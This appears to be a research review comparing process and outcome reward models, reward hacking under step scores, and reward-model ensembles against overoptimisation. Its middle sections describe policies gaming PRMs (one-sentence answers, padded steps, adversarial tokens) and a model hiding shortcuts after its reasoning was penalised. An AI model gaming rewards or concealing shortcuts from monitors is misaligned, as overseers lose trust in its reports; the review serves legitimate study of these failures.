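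Longer solutions also give a model more chances to recover from an error. Because step labels usually stop at the first error, a PRM learns to treat any solution with an error as failed, but reasoning models often notice a mistake and backtrack. The researchers tested this on ProcessBench solutions that contain a faulty step but still reach the right answer, which made up 15.3 per cent of the total. Both PRMs did badly on them, and the 7-billion-parameter versions did worse than the 1.5-billion-parameter ones. The ORMs did better. Their performance dropped when the researchers swapped in steps from other solutions, so they were not just recognising answers.

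This test mixes solutions whose mistakes are later corrected with solutions that reach the right answer by luck, such as the one about Sam's bread. A PRM should reject the lucky solutions, but each rejection counts as a failure. Best-of-n on MMLU-Pro has the same problem, since even a random guess is right one time in ten.

Errors in automatic labels accumulate in the same way. If the labelling model wrongly rejects 5 per cent of sound steps, 40 per cent of sound ten-step solutions and 87 per cent of sound 40-step ones will be labelled as containing an error. In the mathematical test, the generative PRM was much less affected by such noise than the discriminative one. On MMLU-Pro, a filter on its training data seems to have hurt it. The filter kept a critique only if it agreed with the labels on every step up to the first error, which is hard for a long solution. The generative ORM's critiques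 had to agree only on the outcome. The filter left 94,156 critiques for the PRM and 171,780 for the ORM, and too few of the PRM's were of long solutions. The PRM did worst in the domains where the lengths in training and testing differed most. Some of its failure therefore comes from how its training data were prepared, and better labels might remove that part.

The researchers recommend discriminative PRMs for short solutions with clean labels, and generative ORMs for long solutions or mixed subjects when there is enough computing power to generate the critiques. They tested the models only on selecting among answers to questions with checkable answers.

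### Rewarding the steps of a small policy

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) compared outcome and process rewards by using GRPO to train a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K. The outcome reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The process reward was the share of steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

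| Reward | Test accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 33.1 |
| Outcome only | 53.8 |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3 |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1 |
| Process only | 63.7 |

Process rewards alone scored 63.73 per cent, and outcome rewards alone scored 53.75 per cent. With 1,319 test questions, this gap is too large to be sampling error, but each figure comes from a single training run, and another run could give a different result. Variation between runs may also explain why using a small share of process reward did worse than using none.

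The process reward is in effect an answer check applied to every step, with no learned PRM involved. This avoids having to judge steps but requires a worked solution to every problem, and it penalises valid methods that the reference solution doesn't use. The experiment therefore suggests that frequent, accurate feedback helps a weak policy, but it provides little evidence about whether a learned PRM can give that feedback.

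In the detailed results for 45 test questions, 22 per cent of the process-only policy's solutions (about 10) had valid reasoning, compared with 40 per cent (about 18) for outcome-only training. This is less favourable to process rewards than the paper's abstract, where they are credited with more valid steps. The process-only policy wrote long solutions that sometimes repeated or contradicted themselves. The policy trained on 90 per cent process reward had valid reasoning in 60 per cent of its solutions, so a small outcome reward may have helped keep the solutions coherent.

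### Steps that act on data

Data-analysis agents write code, run it and decide what to do next from the output. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, found two reasons existing PRMs fail on this work. First, code can run without an error message and still produce a wrong result. In one case, an agent reported drawing a 5.5-kilometre buffer around planned roads on a map. The saved image had no buffer, but the PRM marked the step correct. Second, agents explore by trial and error. An agent may guess a column name, get an error message and then look up the right name. PRMs often gave such steps very low scores even when the agent went on to solve the task.

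Qiu and colleagues built DataPRM, a generative PRM with 4 billion parameters that can run code to inspect the data before it scores a step. It gives a correct step 1, a recoverable error 0.5 and an unrecoverable error 0. They trained it on about 7,000 examples labelled by a larger model, whose labels matched human judgements in 86 of 100 spot checks. The table shows best-of-n accuracy on DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark, with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen policy.

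| Method of choice | Parameters | n = 4, % | n = 16, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | – | 34.7 | 38.0 |
| Qwen PRM | 7 billion | 29.6 | 24.0 |
| Qwen PRM | 72 billion | 30.2 | 29.1 |
| ThinkPRM | 14 billion | 33.1 | 34.0 |
| Policy's own judgement | 235 billion | 35.6 | 39.8 |
| DataPRM | 4 billion | 37.1 | 40.9 |

All the general PRMs did worse than majority voting. The two Qwen PRMs also got worse when they had more answers to choose from, which suggests overoptimisation. DataPRM beat majority voting by 2.9 points. It also scored higher on ScienceAgentBench, by 25.6 to 23.1 per cent, but that is a difference of two tasks out of 78. Running code seems to help a little. On DABStep with 16 answers, a version that reasoned without running code reached 38.9 per cent, one that could run code reached 39.8, and adding the three-level score raised that to 40.9.

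Qiu and colleagues also used DataPRM to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. Half the reward came from the final answer and half from the average step score. If the final answer and DataPRM's score for the last step disagreed, the final answer took precedence. The policy reached 78.7 per cent on one data-analysis benchmark and 64.8 per cent on another, both higher than with outcome rewards alone. With outcome rewards alone, the policy's answers became less varied and its reward stopped rising after about 200 training steps, whereas with the mixed reward its answers stayed more varied and its reward kept rising.

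### Step scores under the control of an answer check

GRPO learns nothing from a question when every solution in the group is wrong, because each reward then equals the group mean. If each solution has a 2 per cent chance of being right, all 16 in a group are wrong 72 per cent of the time. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found in *VeriGate* that every solution in the group from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy was wrong on 45.6 per cent of MATH questions before training, and on 39.9 per cent after one pass through the data.

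Their method lets a PRM act only on these questions:

- **Some solutions right, some wrong:** only the answer check counts, as in ordinary GRPO.
- **All right:** the PRM stays off, since the policy can already solve the problem.
- **All wrong:** the PRM's step scores replace the answer check.

When the PRM is active, each step receives the sum of the scores from that step to the end of the solution. VeriGate then subtracts the group's average sum and divides by the standard deviation. This lets the policy learn which of several failed attempts was more promising. The table gives the average accuracy on six mathematics tests, weighted equally.

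| Training reward | 1.5B policy, % | 7B policy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check, GRPO | 24.8 | 42.0 |
| Answer check, Dr. GRPO (a revised algorithm) | 26.6 | – |
| Product of step scores, no answer check | 10.0 | 40.9 |
| Product of step scores, only when all solutions fail | 26.7 | – |
| VeriGate's step rewards, no answer check | 21.7 | – |
| VeriGate | 27.8 | 43.6 |

For the smaller policy, the choice of when to use the PRM mattered more than the form of the step reward. Restricting the PRM to failed groups added 16.7 points with the product form and 6.1 points with VeriGate's own rewards. With this restriction, the two forms differed by only 1.1 points.

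Agrawal and colleagues report improvements over GRPO of about 20 and 12 per cent, calculated by averaging the relative gains on each test. In percentage points, the gains are 3.0 and 1.6. For the larger policy, the 50 per cent gain on AIME is one more problem solved out of 30. Dr. GRPO, which uses no step scores, came within 1.2 points of VeriGate for the smaller policy.

The paper also proves that VeriGate's advantages stay the same if every summed score for a question increases by the same amount or by the same factor. A policy therefore gains nothing by inflating all the sums in either of these ways. The proof does not cover a trick that adds the same amount to each step score, because longer solutions then gain more. If every step scores 0.5, the first step of a six-step solution has a sum of 3, and the first step of a three-step solution has a sum of 1.5.

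### What the disagreement depends on

These studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they put step scores to different uses.

| Study | Policy, parameters | Use | Source of step scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 671 billion in the final model | Training | Learned PRM in early attempts | Dropped in favour of answer checks |
| *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* | 3 to 70 billion | Selection | Learned PRMs | Generative ORM best |
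| Palandye and colleagues | 0.5 billion | Training | Reference solutions | Step rewards ahead by 10 points |
| Qiu and colleagues | 235 billion | Selection | PRM that runs code | Ahead of majority voting by 2.9 points |
| Qiu and colleagues | 7 billion | Training | The same PRM, for half the reward | Ahead of outcome rewards alone |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 1.5 and 7 billion | Training | Learned PRM, only when all solutions fail | Ahead of GRPO by 3.0 and 1.6 points |

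When an answer check exists, a PRM is most useful for distinguishing solutions that the check treats alike. All the successful training runs in the table had stored answers to check against. For open-ended requests, DeepSeek used a learned helpfulness model that scored only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. None of these studies compares step and outcome scores on open-ended requests, where developers most need a learned scorer.

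Outcome and process scoring are both harder on long solutions. An outcome reward gives less information about each step, and a PRM has more chances to be wrong. GSM8K solutions are short, whereas R1 averaged 8,793 tokens per problem on a set of competition problems from 2024. But DataPRM helped on tasks with many rounds of trial and error. How a PRM treats mistakes that the policy later corrects may matter as much as solution length.

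Smaller policies seem to benefit more from step rewards, presumably because they produce fewer correct answers to learn from. In DeepSeek's early experiments, outcome rewards did not meaningfully improve the AIME results of models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but models with 32 billion or more improved substantially. Size is not the only factor, since DeepSeek later used the same kind of training to raise a 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in mathematics to 22.3 per cent on AIME. The successful experiments with step rewards in training all used policies of 7 billion parameters or fewer, so they provide little evidence about the largest models.

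A misjudged step can spoil the choice of one answer in selection, but in training the policy can learn to repeat whatever the scorer overrates. Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with the product of step scores from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM as its only reward. Although this PRM is good at finding errors, the policy reached 31 per cent accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 71 per cent when it was trained on the answer check.

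## What happens when a model is trained against step scores

The Qwen PRM that misled Agrawal and colleagues' policy is one of the better models of its size at finding errors. A scorer can therefore do well on solutions that other models have already written and still fail as a training reward. Each step gives the policy another score to inflate, and the policy also controls how many steps it writes. Step scores are therefore not necessarily safer than a single score at the end, even though scoring every step seems to leave less room for cheating.

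### Conflicting surveys

Reward hacking means that a policy earns a high score through behaviour its designers would not endorse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* rates PRMs as harder to hack than ORMs in a comparison table, but the survey by Zheng and colleagues ranks ORMs as the most resistant, ahead of PRMs and hand-written rules. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a PRM can introduce new hacking, because a policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

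Part of this conflict comes from how the term "ORM" is used. Zheng and colleagues list rule-based rewards separately and describe ORMs as trained on outcome labels, so their ORM is a learned model. They say it is resistant because it relies on ground-truth verification, but that is true of an answer check, whereas a learned ORM uses the true answers only during its own training. After that, it can give high scores to wrong solutions, as Cobbe and colleagues found when their system searched over more than 400 solutions.

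The survey's evidence against PRMs is indirect, because it describes the text in a dataset rather than how a policy behaves when it trains against a PRM. Zheng and colleagues measured text lengths in PRM800K and found a standard deviation of 71.7 tokens at the step level and 50.6 at the solution level. They concluded that step scores are noisier and easier to exploit with padding. The second figure presumably refers to the average step length in each solution, since whole solutions normally vary more in length than single steps. Averages tend to vary less than the items that go into them, so a gap like this would be likely with any scorer.

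### Three tests of increasing pressure

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested that behaviour directly, using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM and two Skywork PRMs with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The Skywork models estimate the chance of success after each step, so Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues used the last step's score as the score for the whole solution. The Qwen model looks for errors, so for that model they used the lowest step score.

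The first test involved no optimisation. GPT-4o edited solutions from ProcessBench, and the researchers measured the average change in score.

| Edit | Qwen PRM, 7B | Skywork PRM, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same reasoning in other words | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Same reasoning at greater length | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption in the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
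| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| No question at all | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs correctly ignored changes of wording, but neither reliably detected when a solution no longer fitted its question. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency rather than verify reasoning. That conclusion is too strong for the Qwen model, whose score fell sharply when the numbers no longer matched. They also describe the Skywork model as better at spotting an unrelated question, although the Qwen model's average score fell further.

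In the second test, the researchers used the PRM's gradients, which show how each change to the input would change the score, to search for up to 100 tokens that raise the score of a flawed solution. They fitted the tokens on eight solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME and tried them on eight from the 2025 exam. The smaller Skywork model's average score rose from 0.31 to 0.92, and the tokens that raised it were mostly formatting and connectives such as "Therefore". The larger Skywork model's score rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and the Qwen model's fell from 0.29 to 0.25.

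Tiwari and colleagues say that using the lowest step score made the Qwen model resistant. However, the comparison is not quite even, because they placed the tokens after the solution for the Skywork models and before it for the Qwen model.

The third test was ordinary reinforcement learning, with no attacker. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy trained with GRPO on the 2024 AIME problems, with a PRM's score as its only reward. With the smaller Skywork model as the PRM, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4 per cent. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which contains no mistake for a PRM to penalise.

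This is the same divergence between proxy and gold reward that Gao and colleagues found for whole-answer scores, but here the gold reward is based on true answers. The setting was extreme, though. The exam has only 30 problems, so 3 to 4 per cent is about one problem. The policy could solve almost none of them at the start, so its accuracy had little room to fall and it had few correct solutions to learn from. The experiment shows how far a PRM's score can rise without any improvement in accuracy, but Agrawal and colleagues' result on GSM8K is better evidence about problems a policy can sometimes solve.

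### How much of the gain was style

The policy trained against the Skywork model did not collapse to one sentence. It wrote elaborate solutions that were wrong. To find out what the PRM was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained policy solve problems from the 2025 exam, then reworded its solutions while keeping the mathematics the same. The average scores were:

- untrained policy: 0.246
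- trained policy: 0.641
- trained policy, reworded: 0.472

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that, or 43 per cent. The researchers attribute this share to style. The figure applies to one policy and one PRM, and is valid only if the rewording left the mathematics intact.

The other 57 per cent of the gain, which they call the content component, does not necessarily reflect better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems had hardly moved. Rewording a solution preserves its length, layout and the kinds of step it contains, and the policy may have learned to exploit any of these. The share of the gain that came from hacking could therefore be well above 43 per cent.

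The result also seems to contradict the first test, in which rewording ordinary solutions made almost no difference. The first test used the larger Skywork model, but the most likely explanation is that training led the policy to phrasings that ordinary solutions rarely contain. If so, a PRM can pass a check for stylistic bias on existing text and still reward style once a policy is trained against it.

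### Sums, averages and the worst step

With step scores, the length and layout of a solution can affect its reward even when every score is reasonable. If the scores are positive and the reward is their sum, the policy can increase its reward by padding the solution with extra steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives another common form, in which the reward for a step is the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. This reward is never positive, so each additional step can only lower the sum, and the policy has an incentive to write fewer steps. The policy usually also controls where each step begins and ends, since a "step" is often a block of text between blank lines.

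*Stop Summation* (Cheng et al., 2025) argues that summing step rewards encourages reward hacking, and proposes crediting a solution by its worst step instead. The invented scores below show the effect.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.87 | 0.8 |
| One wrong step | 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.60 | 0.1 |
| The same, plus 12 empty "checks" at 0.95 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.95, … | 13.2 | 0.88 | 0.1 |
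| Opening sentence only | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The padding raises the faulty solution's sum and mean above those of the sound one, but leaves its minimum at 0.1. In training, each step receives the lowest score from that point onwards, instead of the sum of those scores. The first step of the faulty solution therefore also gets 0.1, although nothing is wrong with it. In practice, the method uses a smooth approximation to the minimum, a weighted average in which low scores count far more than high ones.

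Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, give the general rule. Adding m steps with an average score of u to a solution of k steps with an average of r changes the mean by

m(u − r) / (k + m),

which is 12 × 0.35 / 15 = 0.28 in the example. The minimum cannot rise when steps are only added. They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM by editing correct GSM8K solutions so that they ended in a wrong answer, and searching for edits that also raised the score. Padding produced 44 successful attacks when the mean was the solution's score, with a largest gain of 0.294, and one when the minimum was. On a PRM from another series, attacks succeeded under both rules, but the largest gain was only 0.005.

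Fine-tuning the Qwen PRM on the successful attacks reduced the success rate from 14.8 per cent to between 3.7 and 7.4 per cent in a new search. Shihab and Afrin warn against reading too much into such repairs. In a simulation with 576 types of attack, repairing 96 per cent of them still left one that was 62 per cent as severe as the worst original type.

Using the minimum does not prevent the behavior in the last row of the table. A policy can raise its lowest score by correcting its worst step, but also by omitting that step or merging steps. Each additional sound step is another chance for the PRM to give a wrongly low score, so a policy gains by writing the solution as a single block. Cheng and colleagues found that their method delayed hacking, but they considered hacking inevitable when a PRM supplies the only reward. They recommended adding an answer check on about a tenth of the problems.

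### A PRM without labels, and how policies hacked it

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* used the method of Cheng and colleagues to compare two PRMs that differed only in how they were trained. One was trained on PRM800K solutions with their human labels, and the other, uPRM, on the same solutions without labels or answer checks.

Its training signal came from a general language model with 14 billion parameters. The researchers wrote a plus sign after each step before a suspected first error and a minus sign after the suspected step. They then read off the probabilities that the language model gave to those signs. The score for a first error at step j is

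log p₁(+) + … + log p_(j−1)(+) + log p_j(−).

Suppose the model's probabilities for a plus sign after three steps are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4. A first error at step 1 then scores log 0.1 = −2.3, one at step 2 scores log 0.9 + log 0.7 = −0.5, and one at step 3 scores −1.8. "No error" scores −2.2. Step 2 has the highest score, so it is the most plausible location of the first error.

To make these judgements more reliable, the researchers scored about 13 solutions together in one long text, so that the earlier solutions and their signs served as examples for the later ones. The joint score could also be hacked by giving every solution the same verdict, so they penalised batches in which more than 75 per cent of the verdicts were "error in the first step" or "no error". They then used reinforcement learning to train the uPRM, built on the same language model, to give verdicts with high joint scores.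 On ProcessBench it averaged an F1 of 48, compared with 37 for the language model judging each solution separately and 73.5 for the Qwen PRM.

The two PRMs scored almost the same in best-of-8 selection (60.1 per cent for the uPRM and 60.0 for the supervised one) but behaved very differently as training rewards. The researchers trained three Qwen policies on the harder MATH problems, with three runs for each combination of policy and reward. With the supervised PRM as the only reward, all three policies collapsed, the two larger ones within about 50 updates. With the uPRM, the two policies already specialised in mathematics completed all 532 updates without visible reward hacking, but the general 7-billion-parameter policy collapsed after about 100.

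A third PRM helped to explain the difference. It trained by ordinary supervised learning, like the first, but on the uPRM's verdicts in place of the human labels. The general policy hacked each PRM in its own way:

| PRM | Source of labels | What the policy wrote after it collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | People | Empty or almost empty answers |
| uPRM | None | One correct opening step, then nothing |
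| Third PRM | The uPRM's verdicts | A complete solution in one long step |

For example, when asked for the values of n that satisfy |2n − 7| = 3, the policy trained against the uPRM set up the two cases 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3 and stopped without solving them. The uPRM gave this response a reward of 0.99. The researchers inferred that the type of hacking depends mainly on the pattern of labels, since changing the labels alone eliminated the empty answers. One policy is weak evidence for this, and the researchers acknowledge they have not fully explained why the uPRM was more robust.

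The policies improved, including those that later collapsed. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy averaged 47.3 per cent on three tests after training on the uPRM alone, compared with 43.2 per cent with an answer check alone. For runs that collapsed, the reported accuracy comes from the last version saved before the collapse. A developer could find that version without knowing the correct answers, because the policy's responses suddenly became shorter when it collapsed, but reward hacking that developed gradually would be harder to detect.

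Adding an answer check on a tenth of the problems did not reliably help. All the policies trained with the supervised PRM still collapsed, and in one case the small policy collapsed earlier than it had without the check.

### Tying the steps to the outcome

The collapsed policies had found answers in which no step was wrong and no problem was solved. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, tried to close the gap between good steps and a good result with a method called Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM). For each step t, their model predicts h(t), the probability that the solution goes irreparably wrong at this step, given that it had not done so before. The probability that the whole solution of T steps reaches the right answer is then

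S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T)),

and the reward for a step is log(1 − h(t)). If h is 0.05, 0.5 and 0.1 for three steps, S(T) is 0.43. The rewards are −0.05, −0.69 and −0.11, which add up to log 0.43. The sum of the step rewards therefore always corresponds to the estimated chance of a right answer, and padding cannot raise it.

OpenAI's PRM multiplied step probabilities in the same way, and CRM also trains on the product. Training raises S(T) for a correct solution. For an incorrect one, it lowers S(T) and uses a separate term to teach the model where the solution went wrong. Linking the scores to the outcome was not enough without this separate term. In best-of-n on MATH-500, the accuracy of a version without it fell from 47.0 per cent with 8 candidates to 38.2 per cent with 128, below the 44.8 per cent of majority voting. The full version's accuracy rose from 53.0 to 56.6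 per cent.

The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy with several rewards. The table gives the unweighted average over six mathematics tests.

| Source of step scores | Without answer check, % | With answer check, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.7 |
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9 | – |
| PRM with credit by the worst step | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| PRIME | – | 44.5 |
| CRM | 48.5 | 49.7 |

When the policy was trained against the ordinary PRM, its reward rose sharply while its answers became long and repetitive and its accuracy fell. Training against CRM raised reward and accuracy together, even without an answer check. Some of CRM's lead comes from only a few problems. On the 2024 AIME, the policy trained with CRM solved 13 of 30 problems, five more than the policy trained with credit assigned by the worst step, and adding the answer check reduced this to 10.

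Zhang, Shan and colleagues justify their rewards with the same 1999 theorem used for progress rewards, which leave the best policy under the original reward unchanged. But without an answer check there is no original reward, so the policy maximises log S(T), which is the CRM model's own estimate and can be wrong. The formula also doesn't prevent the policy from stopping early, because S can only fall as a solution continues and an empty answer would start at the maximum of 1. Whether a policy can exploit this depends on how the CRM model scores unfinished solutions. The policy in these runs did not, but a stronger policy, or one trained for longer, might.

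### Penalising what the reasoning reveals

Training a policy against a PRM puts pressure on its written reasoning, so the policy could learn to leave out a doubtful step instead of correcting it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a related case, a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Google reported that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but that the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A PRM for mathematics has a different target, because it scores whether each step is valid and does not penalise what the reasoning reveals.

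### Still a single proxy

Scoring each step changes what a policy can exploit, but a PRM is still a single learned proxy for sound reasoning. Using the minimum step score instead of the sum stops the policy from gaining reward by padding its solutions, but it does not correct the PRM's errors. Retraining the PRM during the run, as PRIME does, requires a way to check answers. Of the Skywork and Qwen PRMs, one rewarded elaborate nonsense and the other rewarded responses that only promised to begin. Because these failures differ, Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining PRMs with complementary strengths. They did not test this idea, and it would work only if answers that fool one PRM do not also fool the others.

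## Five reward models against a simulated true reward

Ensembles of reward models are older than PRMs. In 2017, four years before Cobbe and colleagues trained an ORM on school arithmetic, researchers averaged the outputs of several learned reward models and used the disagreement among them to decide which questions to ask people. In 2023, a team from the University of Cambridge and University College London tested whether an ensemble can also keep a language model from over-optimising its reward.

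### Choosing what to ask people

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without giving them the true reward. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A reward model learned from these choices using the Bradley-Terry loss. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a one-legged simulated robot could do backflips.

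The system had three reward models, each trained on its own random sample of the comparisons. The samples were drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appeared several times in a sample and others not at all. Christiano and colleagues rescaled each model's scores separately before averaging them. Without rescaling, a model with a wider range of scores would have more influence on the average.

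The system used disagreement among the three models to choose which pairs of clips to show people. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each model predict which clip a person would prefer, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Christiano and colleagues called this a "crude approximation" to asking the most useful question, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

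They also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In the game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the volleys went on indefinitely. Averaging three models did not prevent this early case of overoptimisation. They addressed it by continuing to collect comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed.

### Whether disagreement reveals error

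Reward models for language usually start as copies of one pretrained language model, which could make ensemble members too similar for their disagreement to be informative. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of summaries. They gave each copy a new random final layer and trained it on a random half of the comparisons.

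The ensemble first selected its own training data. It could select 4,096 comparisons for humans to label, each from 16 random candidates. Picking the comparison with the most disagreement among its members led to no better accuracy than picking at random. This may be because disagreement is a poor measure of the ensemble's uncertainty, because picking the comparison with the most disagreement is a poor way to use that information, or because all the comparisons are about equally useful.

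To test directly whether disagreement predicts error, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human data and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities, which let them calculate the error on every comparison. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 members, disagreement accounted for only about 13 per cent of the variation in error, and an ensemble of this kind is often wrong without any sign of disagreement.

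Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared pretrained model was responsible, but they did not train ensembles from separate pretrained models to check. They also studied only summaries.

Gleave and Irving's result does not rule out ensembles as a protection during optimisation. They measured disagreement on ordinary summaries, whereas optimisation favours answers with unusually high scores, where the members may differ more. Averaging the members' scores can also help when disagreement is uninformative, because it cancels some of the random error in each score. They suggested using disagreement to make reinforcement learning more cautious, but did not try it.

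### The 2023 experiment

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, did try it. They followed the method of Gao and colleagues, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of data and models for simulating training on human feedback. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia series, and the proxy reward models, also from Pythia, had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The experiment had five stages:

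1. The researchers fine-tuned the policy and the proxies on 10,000 instructions with example answers.
2. The policy wrote two answers to each instruction, and the gold model marked the better one. The full training set covered 46,000 instructions.
3. In a second version of the data, the researchers reversed 25 per cent of the labels.
4. They trained five proxies on the same data. The proxies differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples.
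5. They optimised against each proxy alone and against all five together, using best-of-n with n up to 12,500 or PPO for 3,000 steps.

The label noise was meant to imitate human annotators, who typically agree on 60 to 75 per cent of comparisons. If two annotators each make independent mistakes on 25 per cent of pairs, they agree on 62.5 per cent, so the noise was near the upper end of the realistic range. All five proxies learned from the same labels, including the wrong ones, so any benefit from combining them had to come from differences in how they learned.

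Best-of-n at this scale was expensive. Generating 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scoring them took about 700 GPU-hours. To avoid drawing new answers for every value of n, Coste and colleagues sorted the N answers to a prompt from the lowest proxy score to the highest. If n of them are drawn at random, the i-th answer has the highest score with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

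where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four answers and n = 2, the probabilities are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the expected gold score for best-of-n.

### Three aggregation rules

Suppose k reward models give an answer the scores R₁ to R_k. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining them:

- **Mean:** R̄ = (R₁ + … + R_k) / k
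- **Worst case:** the smallest of R₁, …, R_k
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** R̄ − λV, where V is the variance, the average of (R_i − R̄)², and λ sets the price of disagreement

The invented scores below show how the rules can differ.

| Answer | Scores from five models | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9, −0.9 | 1.4 | −0.9 | 0.73 |
| Sound | 1.2, 1.1, 1.3, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.20 |

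Four of the five reward models overrate the suspect answer. Its scores have a variance of 1.34, so the penalty at λ = 0.5 is 0.67. The sound answer's scores have a variance of only 0.004, so its penalty is 0.002. Of the three rules, only the mean selects the suspect answer over the sound one.

With the worst-case rule, a policy can raise its reward only by raising the lowest of the five scores, so one accurate member is enough to stop it from exploiting the others. However, one member that underrates a good answer can also get it rejected. The rule has no setting to tune, but it needs scores on a common scale. If one model scores everything three points lower than the others, the minimum will nearly always be that model's score.

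The uncertainty-weighted rule takes every score into account. Raising one member's score by a small amount ε changes the combined score by

(ε/k) × [1 − 2λ(R_i − R̄)].

This is negative when the member's score is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean. That limit is one point at λ = 0.5 and five points at λ = 0.1. A policy loses reward if it exploits the member beyond the limit. In the table, the rule picks the sound answer only if λ is above 0.15. The best λ also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

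No rule helps when all the models make the same mistake. If the fifth model had given the suspect answer 2.0, the answer's mean would be 1.98, its minimum 1.8 and its penalised score 1.97, and all three rules would have picked it.

### Results with best-of-n

With the 44-million-parameter proxies and no label noise, all three rules ended with a gold score about 30 per cent higher than the average for single proxies. With noise, the improvement was about 75 per cent, although the figure in the abstract is up to 70 per cent. Taking the mean still led to over-optimisation on the noisy data, but the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules did not, up to the largest n tested (a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats).

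These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward model is a convention. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is a gain of 75 per cent, but if every gold score were one point higher, the same improvement would be a gain of 21 per cent. Win rates avoid this problem. Coste and colleagues also calculated how often the gold model preferred an ensemble's answer to a single proxy's, where 50 per cent means no difference. These are some of the results with noisy labels:

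| Proxy size, parameters | Best-of-n, mean, % | Best-of-n, uncertainty-weighted, % | PPO, uncertainty-weighted, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7 | 61.3 | 59.0 |
| 44 million | 57.8 | 58.2 | 63.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3 | 73.8 | 63.1 |

For the 44-million-parameter proxies, the gain of about 75 per cent in gold score amounts to winning 58 comparisons out of 100. The win rates suggest that most of the benefit in best-of-n came from averaging. Penalising disagreement added 3.6 points for the smallest proxies, 0.4 for the middle size and 1.5 for the largest.

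Without label noise, Coste and colleagues found overoptimisation difficult to observe in best-of-n at the values of n they could feasibly run, and they used noisy labels partly to make it visible. The noiseless runs show that ensembles give better answers, but they are a weak test of whether ensembles prevent a decline in true reward.

Among the single proxies, the one with the highest error on held-out comparisons did not over-optimise, while others with lower errors did. A developer who chose one proxy by its held-out error, the usual test, could therefore have picked a worse one, whereas using all five avoids that choice.

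### Results with reinforcement learning

Under PPO without a KL penalty, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules reduced overoptimisation and ended with higher gold scores than the other methods, but their gold scores still fell from their peaks. Adding a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) stopped the decline without a noticeable loss in performance.

A single proxy reward model needed a KL penalty coefficient of 0.2 to stop the decline on the noisy data, which lowered its final gold score. At a KL divergence of 100 nats, the average penalty is 20 points of reward with that coefficient and one point with the smaller coefficient of 0.01. The smaller penalty leaves the policy much more room to improve.

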